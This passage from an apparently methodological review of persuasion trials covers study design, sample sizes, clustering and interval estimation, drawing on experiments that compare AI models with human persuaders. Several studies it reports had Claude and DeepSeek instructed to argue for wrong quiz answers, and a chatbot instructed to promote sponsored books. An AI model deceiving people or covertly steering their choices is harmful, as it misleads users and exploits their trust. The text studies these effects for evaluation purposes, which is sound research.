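The first row, which the team calls *compliance*, is the share of answers that matched the one the persuader pushed. Persuaders pushed right and wrong answers about equally often, so one with no influence would still have scored about 50%, because people would have given the pushed answer anyway about half the time. Compared with that 50%, the human persuaders' score of 59.9% means they changed a net 10 or so answers in every 100, not that they persuaded six people in ten. Claude changed a net 17 or 18.

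Accuracy has a clearer baseline, because 180 people took the quiz alone and scored 70.2%. Compared with that group, accuracy was 12.2 percentage points higher with a truthful Claude and 15.1 points lower with a deceptive one. Truthful human persuaders raised accuracy by 7.8 points, and deceptive ones lowered it by the same amount.

A ceiling effect may explain much of why Claude's advantage over human persuaders was larger when they argued for the wrong answer. Humans arguing for the right answer succeeded 85.1% of the time, so Claude could have beaten them by at most 14.9 points. When they argued for the wrong answer, they succeeded only 35.4% of the time, which left Claude up to 64.6 points to gain.

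The team repeated the analysis without the 12 questions that more than 90% of solo quiz takers had got right. Claude's lead over the human persuaders was then 2.7 points when arguing for right answers, which was no longer significant, and 9.7 points when arguing for wrong ones. Both leads are about 16% of the gap between the humans' score and the maximum possible. The odds ratios for the same questions are also close, at 1.54 and 1.64. These results are little evidence that Claude is especially good at deception. As a remedy, the team suggests using questions that about half of people get right unaided.

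#### DeepSeek, and the effect of being caught out

In a follow-up with 559 new participants, the team replaced Claude with DeepSeek v3, another model that is now old, and compared it with the human persuaders from the first experiment instead of recruiting new ones. The comparison used only the two kinds of question that both experiments included. Quiz takers followed DeepSeek 62.6% of the time and humans 59.3%. The gap is 3.2 points, with an interval of about −0.3 to 6.7, so it may be due to chance.

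DeepSeek's lead was significant for wrong answers (34.7% against 28.2%) but not for right ones (91.9% against 89.8%), where scores were even closer to the ceiling. The baseline wasn't paired, so differences between the two sets of quiz takers could account for some of either gap.

DeepSeek's success rate fell by about 0.8 points per question, much as Claude's had, while human persuaders' stayed steady. Part of the reason may be that people noticed when the models argued for wrong answers. The team looked at quiz takers who had stayed at least 80% confident in the right answer while Claude argued for the wrong one. Compliance with Claude fell from 72.6% before such an episode to 60.5% after it, while compliance with human persuaders barely changed (60.0% before and 59.1% after). It isn't clear why compliance with humans didn't fall in the same way.

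The number of questions is therefore part of how the outcome is defined. A team studying a stranger's first message should look at the first question, while a team studying an assistant that people consult every day should look at the last few. Attitude trials may show less fading, because a persuadee can seldom catch a persuader in a plain error on a question such as whether road pricing is a good idea.

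### Choosing a book

Choosing between products at least involves people's own tastes, whereas few people care much who first swam the Channel. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 regular e-book readers to pick a book from a real catalogue. Software randomly marked a fifth of the books as sponsored, so about 20% of people would have picked one by chance. Of those using a search engine that ranked sponsored books near the top, 22.4% picked one, compared with 61.2% of those using a chatbot instructed to promote them.

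A shift that large doesn't require much persuasion if people hardly mind which book they get. The team checked how much people valued their book by offering them $1 in exchange for it. Between 30% and 39% kept their book in each condition, with no significant differences between conditions, so people seem to have valued the chatbot's recommendations about as much as books they had found by searching. But most participants preferred the dollar, so the chatbot was largely steering people among books they didn't value very highly.

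The experiment had no human salesperson, so it gives no persuasion delta, but its two methods would work just as well in a trial that had one. Choosing the target at random shows how often people would have picked it anyway, and offering to buy the choice back shows how much it mattered to them.

### Giving away part of a bonus

The most demanding outcome in the main trials is a donation of money. In an experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues, each persuadee had a conversation that typically lasted 10 minutes, then decided how much of a £1 bonus to give to Save the Children. The human persuaders were 18 canvassers from Appco UK, a firm that had raised £824,297 for the charity from 22,583 donors between 2016 and 2023. The AI was Claude Opus 4.6, which was instructed to give concrete facts about what individual donations achieve.

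The AI raised donations by 21.3 pp of the bonus and the canvassers raised them by 6.6 pp, a difference of 14.7 pp (95% CI 11.3 to 18.1). The AI did better both because it persuaded more people to give something (6.0 pp more, 2.6 to 9.5) and because its donors gave more of the bonus on average (12.9 pp more, 10.0 to 15.8). The two arms had different donors, however, so the 12.9 pp may not equal the AI's effect on people who would have donated to either persuader. It may understate that effect if the AI also persuaded reluctant people who gave only a little.

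Persuadees also rated the AI above the canvassers on all 14 questions about how their partner had tried to win them over, including those about emotion as well as facts. The team acknowledges that people who feel convinced may give high marks for everything, which is another reason to treat ratings as secondary outcomes.

The obvious objection is that very little money was at stake. Each percentage point of the bonus was worth one penny, so the AI's advantage over the professionals was less than 15p a person, whereas the firm's real donors had given £36.50 each on average. Persuadees were also giving away money that the researchers had just handed them, which probably hurts less than spending their own. Ten minutes of a canvasser's time, at £140 an hour, cost over £23 and brought in an extra 6.6p.

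The team calls the outcome low-stakes. The comparison still holds, because both arms offered the same £1, and even a small cost makes a donation better evidence than a rating. But with so little at stake, it is risky to assume that the AI would keep its lead when someone is deciding on £20 a month. People might want more reassurance before a commitment like that, and a human may be better at giving it.

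Researchers could raise the stakes without raising a trial's budget by promising a £50 bonus to one persuadee in 50, chosen by lottery, and asking everyone beforehand how much of it they would give. The expected cost is still £1 a head, but each decision now concerns £50.

### When attitudes and actions disagree

Attitudes may not be a good substitute for actions, although ratings are much easier to collect. The main evidence for this comes from the petition trial, *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*. It had no human persuaders, but its two experiments measured both attitudes and actions in 14,779 people. Participants talked to a model about a real UK petition, on subjects such as child poverty or facial recognition, and rated their support again. They could then sign the petition with their own name and email address.

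The conversations raised petition signing by 19.7 percentage points, but there was no sign that the versions of the chatbot that changed attitudes more also changed behaviour more. Giving people information seemed to drive the change in attitudes but not the change in behaviour. Attitudes changed mostly among people who didn't already support the petition, while the extra signatures came mostly from people who did.

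The missing correlation in the second experiment doesn't prove that attitudes and behaviour are unrelated, because the eight strategies for prompting action differed little from one another. If every strategy produces about the same number of signatures, there is hardly any variation for attitudes to predict. Older research suggests that effects on attitudes do predict effects on behaviour. *Using survey experiment pretesting to support future pandemic response* describes a review by O'Keefe of 317 studies that each compared two messages. The message with the larger effect on attitudes also had the larger effect on behaviour in 49 of 60 comparisons (82%).

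These findings may be compatible. Attitudes could be a decent guide to which of two quite different messages works better, but a poor one to small differences between chatbots that are all instructed to persuade. AI beat professional canvassers on both outcomes, by 5.9 pp on attitudes and 14.7 pp on donations. But the AI had different instructions in the two experiments, so even this agreement doesn't show that a chatbot built to change minds would also raise the most money.

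A team should therefore measure the outcome it cares about and preregister it as the single primary outcome. If it measures five outcomes and chooses the main one after seeing the results, it has five chances to find an advantage by luck. It can still report the other outcomes as secondary results.

The choice of outcome also affects whom to recruit. If a road-pricing campaign wants to win over opponents, its trial should measure attitudes and can exclude people who already agree, which avoids a ceiling effect. A trial for a campaign that wants signatures needs to include supporters, because they are the most likely to sign and excluding them would remove most of the effect.

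### How long the effect lasts

In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues invited all participants back. In the attitude experiments, 2,782 people, about 69% of the original persuadees, rated the same policies again 5 to 10 months after their conversations. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 to 1.9 percentage points (95% CI 0.4 to 3.3) and the human effect from 7.3 to 0.4 points (−1.1 to 1.9). The AI's lead had shrunk to 1.5 points (0.5 to 2.4), about a quarter of its original size.

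The AI kept 14% of its effect and the humans kept 5%, but the intervals are too wide to conclude that AI persuasion lasts better. The upper end of both intervals is about 26%. Return rates were similar in the AI and human arms, and the AI's lead remained in checks for selective dropout, though the team hadn't preregistered the follow-up.

Hackenburg and colleagues argue that effects lasting for months are hard to explain as answers meant to please researchers. That seems right for the 1.9 points that remained. The other 11 points could have been real changes of mind that wore off, or answers that never reflected a change of mind, and the follow-up can't separate the two.

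In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. Together with the 14% remaining at 5 to 10 months, this looks like steady decay, although the models and issues differed. The study of moral judgements found that its effects had grown after two weeks, but it had only 53 participants, so the result needs replicating before anyone relies on it.

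People from the donation experiment received a new £1 bonus about four and a half months later. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on how much of it they gave, and the difference between the two was 1.4 pp (−2.2 to 5.0). This matters less than the decay in attitudes, because Save the Children kept the original donations. Persuasion doesn't need to last if people act on the spot, but a change of opinion about road pricing is of little use to a campaign if it fades before polling day.

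The trial should therefore measure the outcome at the time people would make the decision. For a donation or a petition, that is straight after the conversation. If a campaign plans to contact voters a week before a referendum, the trial should follow people up after a week, and a result from ten months later would be far too pessimistic. The difference between the AI and the human baseline will usually have shrunk by the time of a delayed follow-up, so the team needs more persuadees than it would for an immediate rating.

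If persuadees learn in a debriefing straight after the session that their partner was trying to persuade them, any follow-up rating will reflect that news as well as the delay. In the book experiment, the share of people who kept their book fell by about 5 percentage points in each of the arms where the chatbot promoted books, once participants learned which books the software had marked as sponsored. Debriefing people after the follow-up would avoid the problem, but they might then believe a model's false claims for months. Holding the follow-up within a week, with the full debriefing at the end of it, keeps that period short.

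## Setting the sample size when many conversations share one persuader

A trial needs more persuadees to detect a smaller difference. Before recruiting, a team should choose the smallest difference it would want to detect and calculate how many persuadees would give the trial enough *power*, which is the probability of a statistically significant result if the true difference is that large. Many teams aim for 90%.

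The calculation uses the *standardised effect* d, the difference between two arms divided by the standard deviation of individual results. If changes in rating have a standard deviation of 20 points, a delta of 5 pp is a d of 0.25. For two equal arms, the number of persuadees needed in each is

n = 2(1.96 + 1.28)² ÷ d²

In the numerator, 2 × (1.96 + 1.28)², the 1.96 limits false positives to 5%, the 1.28 gives 90% power, and the 2 accounts for chance variation in both arms. The numerator is about 21, so detecting a d of 0.27 requires 21 ÷ 0.27² = 288 people per arm.

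Liu and colleagues planned their paid quiz for a d of about 0.27, with 300 quiz takers for each persuasion arm. To arrive at this plan, they ran a pilot with 35 people, then simulated the experiment 1,000 times, assuming that the model would raise compliance by 10 points and human persuaders by 5, and counted how often their planned analysis detected the difference. Simulation takes more work than the formula, but researchers can also use it to compare designs. Liu and colleagues found that asking ten questions per person, instead of the pilot's five, used resources efficiently.

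The table applies the formula to differences from earlier sections, assuming a standard deviation of 20 points throughout.

| Comparison | Difference (pp) | d | People per arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI v. random laypeople | 8.2 | 0.41 | 125 |
| AI v. elite debaters | 4.6 | 0.23 | 397 |
| Information prompt v. basic prompt | 2.29 | 0.11 | about 1,600 |
| Assisted v. unassisted humans (invented) | 2 | 0.10 | about 2,100 |
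| Commercial models with and without a reward model | 0.63 | 0.03 | about 21,200 |

These are the numbers of persuadees who must give a final rating, so a team that expects to lose 5% of them should divide each number by 0.95 to find how many to recruit.

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends a stricter threshold of p < 0.005 for new claims, which raises the critical value from 1.96 to 2.81 and the sample size by about 60%. Where no better estimate of the effect size exists, it advises planning "conservatively" for a d of 0.3 to 0.4. That isn't conservative for persuasion, because with a standard deviation of 20 points it means a difference of 6 to 8 pp, which is more than the AI's lead over elite debaters.

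Hackenburg and colleagues did no power calculation and instead preregistered that they would recruit as many people as their budget, timetable and recruitment website allowed. Their target for each human class was 1,000 conversations, and comparing two arms of that size gives 90% power to detect a difference of 2.9 pp. That was ample for their main comparisons but less adequate for coaching, where the interval around the debaters' estimated gain of 1.0 pp implies 90% power only for gains of about 2.5 pp or more. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a proposal for reporting AI evaluations, asks researchers to justify their sample size and state the effect they could detect. Stating the detectable effect is most useful beside a result like the coaching one, which readers might otherwise take as proof that coaching doesn't work.

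### Conversations that share a persuader

The formula assumes that each persuadee's result is unrelated to everyone else's. This was reasonable in the quiz, where 354 human persuaders talked to one quiz taker each. The assumption fails when 20 canvassers hold 1,000 conversations, 50 each. If one canvasser is unusually good, all 50 of their partners will tend to move further than average, so those 50 results provide less information about canvassers in general than results from 50 different canvassers would.

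Suppose J persuaders share N conversations equally. Let τ be the standard deviation of the persuaders' true effects, which is the between-persuader variation, and σ the standard deviation of results among people who talk to the same persuader. The variance of the human arm's average is then

variance = τ²/J + σ²/N

The first term is the variance due to which persuaders the team happened to recruit, and only recruiting more persuaders reduces it. The second is the variance due to which persuadees those persuaders happened to meet, and more conversations reduce it. The standard error is the square root of the sum of the two terms. The table uses σ = 20 and N = 1,000.

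| τ (pp) | Persuaders (J) | τ²/J | σ²/N | Standard error (pp) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.67 |
| 1 | 100 | 0.01 | 0.40 | 0.64 |
| 5 | 20 | 1.25 | 0.40 | 1.28 |
| 5 | 100 | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.81 |

An analysis that ignored the persuaders would give a standard error of about 0.63 in every row. That is nearly right when τ is 1, but half the true figure for 20 persuaders with a τ of 5. If those 20 persuaders are compared with a model arm of 1,000 conversations, the trial has 90% power to detect a delta of 4.6 pp, not the 2.9 pp the team expects. If there were no true difference, the analysis of that trial would still give a statistically significant result about 22% of the time, instead of 5%.

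More conversations would barely help that trial. Doubling them to 2,000 lowers the human arm's standard error from 1.28 to 1.20, and no number of conversations could bring it below 1.12. Spreading the original 1,000 conversations over 40 persuaders lowers the standard error to 1.01. When τ is 1, adding conversations helps more than adding persuaders. Doubling the conversations cuts the standard error from 0.67 to 0.50, while doubling the persuaders cuts it only to 0.65.

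Given these two terms, doubling the number of persuaders helps more than doubling the number of conversations if each persuader already holds more than σ²/τ² conversations. With σ = 20, that threshold is 16 conversations when τ is 5 and 400 when τ is 1.

Uneven workloads make the problem worse. Suppose 5 of the 20 persuaders hold 140 conversations each and the other 15 hold 20 each. The total is still 1,000, but the first term is as large as it would be with fewer than 10 equally busy persuaders. Fast, keen persuaders will take most of the conversations if the software lets them, so it's worth limiting how many each person can hold.

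### How much persuaders differ

Trials of talking therapies have the same problem, because one therapist treats many patients. Statisticians call the design *partially nested* when the comparison arm has no such clustering (Roberts, Batistatou and Roberts, 2015, *Design and analysis of trials with a partially nested design*). A trial that compares many human persuaders with one model has this structure.

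Therapy researchers usually describe the clustering with the *intraclass correlation*, τ²/(τ² + σ²), the share of total variation that comes from differences between therapists. *Multisite randomised controlled trial of a novel dialogical therapy*, a plan for a trial in people who hear distressing voices, assumes a value of 0.02. *Increasing access to CBT for psychosis patients* assumes 0.05. Without clustering, that trial would have needed 37 patients per arm. The researchers planned for 48, treated by six therapists, and still expected slightly less than 90% power.

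With a σ of 20 points, these correlations correspond to a τ of 2.9 and 4.6 pp. Hackenburg and colleagues' pooled estimate of τ was only 0.7 pp, a correlation of about 0.001. In their attitude experiment, 19 canvassers held all 975 conversations. If the pooled estimate applies to these canvassers, their small number hardly matters, and the arm's standard error is about 0.66 pp. If their τ were 5 pp, the standard error would be 1.31 pp.

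The low estimate is reassuring for text chats with strangers, but it comes from one research programme. Persuaders may well differ more on the phone or on a doorstep, where voice and manner matter. They may also differ more when a model is available to them. If half the persuaders in an assisted arm use it and gain 4 pp while the rest ignore it, that alone creates a between-persuader standard deviation of 2 pp.

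A pilot with ten persuaders gives only a very rough estimate of how much persuaders vary (τ). It seems wiser to calculate the sample size for several values of τ, such as 1, 3 and 5, and recruit enough persuaders for the trial to be useful even at the highest value.

### One model is a sample of one

A model arm with one model and one prompt has only one persuader, no matter how many conversations it includes. The trial can support conclusions about people like those the team recruited, but only about that one model with those instructions. The model arm's narrow confidence interval does not reflect variation between models.

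In the quiz study, Claude clearly beat the human persuaders, but DeepSeek didn't. On the question types used in both of the study's experiments, people followed Claude more often than DeepSeek, by 4.6 percentage points. This difference was significant, although the team hadn't randomly assigned people between the two models. A team that tested only DeepSeek could have reported that language models were no more persuasive than paid humans.

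Suppose that leading models differ in persuasiveness with a standard deviation of 2 pp. If a trial uses one model for 1,000 conversations, its estimate of the average effect across leading models has a variance of 2²/1 + 0.4 = 4.4 and a standard error of 2.1 pp. Using five models for 200 conversations each reduces the variance to 2²/5 + 0.4 = 1.2 and the standard error to 1.1 pp, without more persuadees. A charity that has already bought a particular chatbot can ignore the variation between models, since it only needs to know about that chatbot.

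The same reasoning applies to instructions, which are as easy to vary as models. Hackenburg and colleagues used six models across their experiments but only one strategy for changing attitudes, which was to provide information. Their results therefore cover several leading models given that instruction, but don't show by how much models given ordinary prompts would have outperformed the same people.

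Trials also need to sample issues, because the model's lead over humans can differ between them. An issue on which everybody is easy to persuade does not distort the lead by itself, because it raises persuasion in both arms. In the Hackenburg trial, the lead ranged from 3.0 to 9.6 pp across the ten policy issues. Some of that spread is chance, but a team that tested only one issue could have reported a lead of either size. If the true lead varies between issues with a standard deviation of 2 pp, using a single issue adds 4 to the variance of the delta, while using ten adds 0.4, the same as the chance variation from 1,000 persuadees.

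Röttger and colleagues drew propositions at random from a set of 100, which makes it easier to generalise their results to other mainstream political questions. Letting the debaters choose the ten issues in the Hackenburg trial gave the humans their best chance, but it was a poor way to estimate the AI's average lead across political issues.

### What strict pairing gains

In a strictly paired baseline, each persuader serves as their own comparison, so differences in skill partly cancel. If n persuaders each have one average score with the model and one without it, then

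Var(difference) = 2σ²(1 − r)/n

In this formula, σ is the standard deviation of the persuaders' average scores, not of single conversations, and r is the correlation between their scores in the two conditions. When r is zero, the variance is the same as for two separate groups of n persuaders, and it falls as r approaches 1.

For example, 50 persuaders might each hold ten conversations alone and ten with the model. If τ is 5 and single conversations have a standard deviation of 20 points, each average has a variance of 5² + 20²/10 = 65. Only the 25 from skill is common to both conditions, so r is 25/65, or 0.38. Pairing cuts the variance of the delta from 2.6 to 1.6 and its margin of error from 3.2 to 2.5 pp. It also halves the number of persuaders to recruit, because two separate groups would need 100.

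If τ is only 1, however, r falls to 0.02 and pairing cuts the variance only from 1.64 to 1.60. The evidence from text chats therefore suggests that pairing persuaders reduces the recruitment needed but barely improves precision.

That makes carry-over a more serious objection. When persuaders reuse what they learned from the model, the delta is biased, and an estimate's mean squared error is its variance plus its squared bias. With a τ of 5, pairing reduces the variance by 1.0, so a bias of 1 pp cancels the gain. With a τ of 1, a bias of 0.2 pp is enough. The bias in the earlier carry-over example was 0.5 pp, so pairing would still have been worthwhile with a τ of 5 but harmful with a τ of 1.

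The correlation also falls if some persuaders gain more from the model than others, and a team is unlikely to know by how much. *Obsessive Compulsive Treatment Efficacy Trial (OCTET)*, a clinical trial plan in which the same 24 therapists supervise two treatments, similarly relies on an assumed value for how consistent therapists would be across treatments, because there was no direct estimate.

Pairing persuadees may be more useful. Röttger and colleagues found that differences between readers explained more of the variation in how their texts were judged than differences between writers or propositions did. Each reader had judged several paragraphs, and adjusting for whether the previous one was human or AI-assisted barely changed the results. A live trial could similarly give each persuadee one conversation with a human and one with a model, on different issues and in random order. But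 the contrast might reveal which partner was which, so carry-over is a greater worry than with short texts.

### Comparing models, or groups of people

The difference between two model arms is usually smaller than the difference between a model and a human. Detecting the 0.63 percentage point gain that a reward model gave commercial models would take over 42,000 people in a simple two-arm trial, which is why the experiments in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* had to be so large. A trial with 400 people per arm could detect the AI's lead over elite debaters, but would have little chance of showing which of two good prompts is better.

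Testing whether the delta differs between groups, such as younger and older persuadees, also requires a large sample. Each group contains half the sample, so its delta has twice the variance of the overall delta, and subtracting one group's delta from the other's doubles the variance again. Detecting a difference as large as the overall delta therefore requires four times the sample needed to detect the overall delta, as *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* also notes. With a standard deviation of 20 points, detecting an overall delta of 5 pp requires 336 people per arm. Detecting a 5 pp difference between the groups' deltas requires 1,344 per arm, and detecting a more plausible difference of 2.5 pp requires about 5,400.

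Hackenburg and colleagues used over 11,000 conversations to test whether 14 characteristics of the persuadees changed the AI's lead. Only starting attitude and knowledge of the issue clearly did. The lead was 7.0 pp for people a quarter of the way up the range of knowledge and 5.4 pp for those three-quarters of the way up. Finding a gap that small took a very large trial, and the other 12 characteristics may have had effects too small for even a trial of this size to detect.

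Testing each group separately doesn't test whether the model's advantage over humans differs between groups. A significant result among the young (p = 0.03) and a non-significant one among the old (p = 0.08) could easily occur even if the advantage is the same in both. A team whose sample is too small to test the difference directly should say so and treat any differences between groups as exploratory.

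### Is power the right aim?

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* recommends prioritising description over statistical power. It reports a pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory in which ten employees without laboratory experience spent about three days trying to make bacteria produce proinsulin, a precursor of insulin. All had internet access, and five also had ChatGPT. Three of the five with ChatGPT finished on the first attempt, compared with one of the five without it. If ChatGPT made no difference, a gap at least that large would still occur about half the time.

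Romero-Severson and colleagues, who ran the pilot, argue that formal hypothesis tests don't make sense here because people's aptitude and motivation vary too much and success is too hard to measure. They would rather record each mistake and watch how people use the model. While preparing the study, for instance, they noticed that an earlier version of ChatGPT kept telling volunteers to press a red button on equipment that had none. They would have missed this mistake if they had measured only the success rate. It suggests that a model could refuse to give instructions for specific equipment as a practical safeguard.

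Their rule of thumb is that the group using AI should be about as large as the inverse of the probability that a real attacker would give up after a failed attempt. For a determined attacker with a 1% chance of giving up, that means 100 people, which they consider enough to detect successes that occur about 1% of the time. At that rate, a group of 100 would still have no successes 37% of the time. They also accept that a larger study is better, other things being equal.

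Their case is much weaker for persuasion. An observer can see whether bacteria grew, but nobody can tell by reading a conversation whether it moved someone by 8 points or 12, or what they would have said without it. Variation between people is a reason to use random assignment and a large sample, and a persuasion trial can do both. With only 100 people per arm, a trial would have 90% power only for differences of about 9 pp or more, and the AI's lead over every class of human in the Hackenburg attitude experiments was smaller than that.

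Only three of the 16 uplift studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed had more than 1,000 participants. McCaslin and colleagues ask that reports make clear what a study does and doesn't have the statistical power to show, especially when a limited budget has kept the sample small.

A small study can still put an upper limit on an effect. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) concludes that the average benefit of AI on its laboratory tasks was probably modest, with a 95% upper limit of 2.6 times the success rate without AI. That limit is more useful to a regulator than "not significant" would be. A persuasion trial can also report a limit, for example that a model added at most 4 percentage points to the persuasive effect of the people using it.

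Descriptive work is most useful for the assisted arm, because so little is known about how people use a model while someone waits for their reply. A team could watch 20 persuaders at work before the main trial, fix whatever makes them ignore the model's suggestions, and then recruit the 2,000 or so persuadees per arm needed to detect a gain of 2 percentage points. Otherwise it may spend its whole budget precisely measuring the effect of a tool that presents suggestions badly.

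## Estimating the difference and reporting it

The simplest estimate of the persuasion delta is the model arm's average final rating minus the unassisted arm's. Anything a team adds to this calculation should make the estimate more precise or make its interval reflect the uncertainty more accurately. In a large randomised trial, these additions rarely change the estimate much, so a delta that appears only after adjustment deserves some suspicion.

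### From a subtraction to a regression

The paid quiz run by Liu and colleagues is simple enough to rework by hand. Quiz takers gave the answer Claude was pushing 67.52% of the time and the answer a human was pushing 59.91% of the time, a difference of 7.61 points. Individual scores had a standard deviation of 20.21 points in the Claude arm and 19.44 in the human arm, with about 350 people in each. The standard error of the difference combines the two:

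standard error = √(20.21²/350 + 19.44²/350) = √2.25 = 1.50

95% CI = 7.61 ± 1.96 × 1.50 = 4.7 to 10.6

The difference is 7.61, with a published interval of 4.66 to 10.56. Dividing the difference by the typical standard deviation of 19.8 gives a standardised effect, d, of 0.38. This simple calculation works because each human persuader talked to only one quiz taker, so the results are independent.

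It's better to report the difference in points before d, because d depends on how many questions are averaged into each person's score. Here, each score averages ten questions. With five, scores would have varied more from person to person, and the same lead of 7.61 points would have produced a smaller d.

In attitude trials, persuadees also give a rating before the conversation, and using this rating makes the estimate more precise. Suppose ratings have a standard deviation of 30 points, first and final ratings correlate at 0.8, and each arm has 300 persuadees.

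| Analysis | Remaining standard deviation | Margin of error on the delta (pp) |
|---|---|---|
| Compare final ratings and ignore the first | 30 | ±4.8 |
| Compare changes in rating | 30 × √(2 × (1 − 0.8)) = 19.0 | ±3.0 |
| Predict the final rating from the first and the arm | 30 × √(1 − 0.8²) = 18.0 | ±2.9 |

The last row is a regression, which estimates from the data how much of a difference in starting ratings carries over to the final ones. Ignoring the first rating assumes that none of it does, and comparing changes assumes that all of it does. This matters when the arms start with different average ratings. In Walter's immigration experiment, the chatbot did better than the humans on change but worse on final position, because its group had started 0.073 points further from the midpoint. A regression would put the chatbot ahead if more than about a third of that gap carried over, though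 only by a few hundredths of a point.

Hackenburg and colleagues add further terms. In the notation of the statistical software R, their preregistered regression for the attitude experiments is

post ~ pre + issue + group + attempt + (1 | persuader) + (1 | persuadee)

The "~" means "depends on".

| Term | Meaning | Why it is there |
|---|---|---|
| post | The persuadee's average rating on three items after the conversation | It is the outcome |
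| pre | The same average before the conversation | It makes the estimate more precise |
| issue | Which of the ten policy stances the pair discussed | An arm that happened to get easier issues would otherwise look more persuasive |
| group | The arm, with the control as the reference | It gives each arm's effect |
| attempt | How many conversations the persuadee had already had | People may respond differently once they know the task |
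| (1 \| persuader) | A separate level for each persuader | Conversations with one persuader tend to have similar results |
| (1 \| persuadee) | A separate level for each persuadee | 4,055 people took part in 16,088 conversations |

The last two terms are *random intercepts*. Each persuader can be somewhat above or below the average for their arm. The regression assumes that these deviations follow a bell curve and estimates its width, which is the between-persuader variation.

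The group term gives each arm's effect relative to the control. The persuasion delta is the difference between two of these effects. For example, 12.9 pp for the AI minus 8.3 pp for the elite debaters gives a delta of 4.6 pp.

The donation experiment used a different regression. Each persuadee made only one donation decision, so there was no earlier donation to adjust for. The team instead adjusted for people's prior support for the charity, stated willingness to donate, age and political ideology. Attempt and persuadee terms were unnecessary because everyone took part only once.

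If a trial uses only one AI model and all the model's conversations carry the same persuader label, the regression can't separate the model's individual effect from the effect of the AI arm. The usual fix is to give random intercepts only to the human persuaders.

### Intervals when there are only 18 or 19 persuaders

Hackenburg and colleagues calculate every interval as the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. The 1.96 comes from the normal distribution and is right when the standard error is known accurately, which may not be the case with 18 canvassers. A t distribution with 17 degrees of freedom allows for a standard error estimated from 18 people and replaces 1.96 with 2.11. At worst, this widens the interval for the AI's lead in donations from 14.7 ± 3.4 to 14.7 ± 3.7, which makes no substantive difference.

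The bigger risk is that a regression badly underestimates how much persuaders differ. Even with 56 elite debaters, the estimate of that variation was exactly zero. If it is wrongly zero, the regression treats conversations by the same persuader as unrelated and gives an interval that is too narrow. A simple check is to average the results for each of the 18 canvassers and calculate the human arm's interval from those averages. If that interval is much wider than the regression's, it is the safer one to report.

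### Testing the difference itself

As with groups of persuadees, a significant result for one arm and a non-significant result for another don't show that the two arms differ. Assisted humans might beat the control significantly while unassisted humans don't, even if the difference between the two human arms isn't significant.

Something similar happened in a well-known trial with GPT-4. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) had 900 Americans hold short written debates on subjects such as school uniforms. Software randomly assigned each person a side and an opponent, either another participant or GPT-4. In some debates, the opponent saw the person's age, gender, ethnicity, education, employment status and politics. Participants rated their agreement with the proposition from 1 to 5 before and after the debate. The table compares each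 kind of opponent with a human opponent who saw no personal data.

| Opponent | Change in the odds of greater agreement with the opponent | 95% CI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 with personal data | +81.2% | +26.0% to +160.7% |
| GPT-4 without personal data | +21.9% | −16.2% to +77.3% |
| Human with personal data | −15.7% | −42.2% to +23.0% |

Only the result for GPT-4 with personal data is significant, but this doesn't show that the data made GPT-4 more persuasive. Showing that requires a direct comparison of the two GPT-4 arms. The article originally reported a significant difference between them (p = 0.04) because of a calculation error. *Author Correction* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, September 2026) gives the correct figure, a 48.7% rise in the odds with an interval from −2.9% to +127.6% (p = 0.07). Personal data may well have helped GPT-4, but the trial can't rule out that it made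 no difference.

The corrected article still concludes that GPT-4 used personal data more effectively than humans did. Testing that conclusion requires comparing the data's effect for GPT-4 with its effect for humans. The data multiplied GPT-4's odds by 1.487 and the humans' odds by 0.843, so the ratio of the two effects is 1.76. Assuming the two estimates are independent, the published intervals imply a range of about 1.0 to 3.1 for this ratio. The conclusion is plausible, but its statistical significance is borderline.

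GPT-4's lead when it had personal data was not significant on the topics where people held the strongest opinions (+64.2%, interval −14.7% to +216.1%). But the estimate is still large and the interval is very wide, so the result is little evidence that personalisation stops working on those topics.

### Difference, ratio or odds ratio

The persuasion delta is the difference between the AI and human effects. It is the safest summary because it makes sense even if the human effect is zero or negative. Ratios get more attention, such as the finding that the AI's effect on donations was about three times the canvassers' (21.3 ÷ 6.6 = 3.2). Hackenburg and colleagues give an interval for each effect and for their difference, and readers can use *Fieller's method* to convert these into an interval for the ratio.

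If the true ratio R of the AI's effect to the canvassers' effect were 3, the AI's estimated effect minus three times the canvassers' estimated effect would differ from zero only by chance. Fieller's method keeps every value of R for which the AI's estimated effect minus R times the canvassers' is within its margin of error of zero.

1. Take half the width of each published interval as its margin of error. This gives 4.7 for the AI's effect, 5.05 for the canvassers' and 3.4 for the difference.
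2. Work out how much error the two effects share, mostly because they have the same control arm. In squared margins, this is (4.7² + 5.05² − 3.4²) ÷ 2 = 18.0.
3. Write down the condition for keeping a value of R: (21.3 − 6.6R)² ≤ 4.7² − 2 × 18.0 × R + 5.05² × R².
4. Multiply out and collect the terms, which gives 18.1R² − 245.1R + 431.6 ≤ 0.
5. Solve the quadratic. The condition holds for R between 2.1 and 11.5.

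The AI was about three times as effective as the canvassers, but the data are compatible with anything from about 2 to 11 times. The interval is lopsided because the canvassers' effect may have been as small as 1.5 percentage points, and dividing by such a small number makes the ratio large. If the interval for the canvassers' effect had included zero, the ratio would have had no finite upper limit.

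The threefold ratio compares the increases over the control arm, not the total amounts people gave. If people in the control arm had given 30p on average, those in the AI arm would have given about 51p and those in the canvasser arm about 37p, making the AI arm's total about 1.4 times the canvasser arm's.

#### What 81% higher odds means

Salvi and colleagues used odds because the step from 1 to 2 on their five-point scale may not mean the same as the step from 3 to 4. Before the analysis, they reversed the ratings of anyone arguing for the proposition, so that a higher number always meant more agreement with the opponent. Their regression then uses only the order of the ratings. An earlier version of the study with 820 participants, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2024), in *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models*, gives the full equation. In simplified form,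 for each cut-off *a* from 1 to 4,

log(odds of a final rating above *a*) = level for *a*, given the first rating + β

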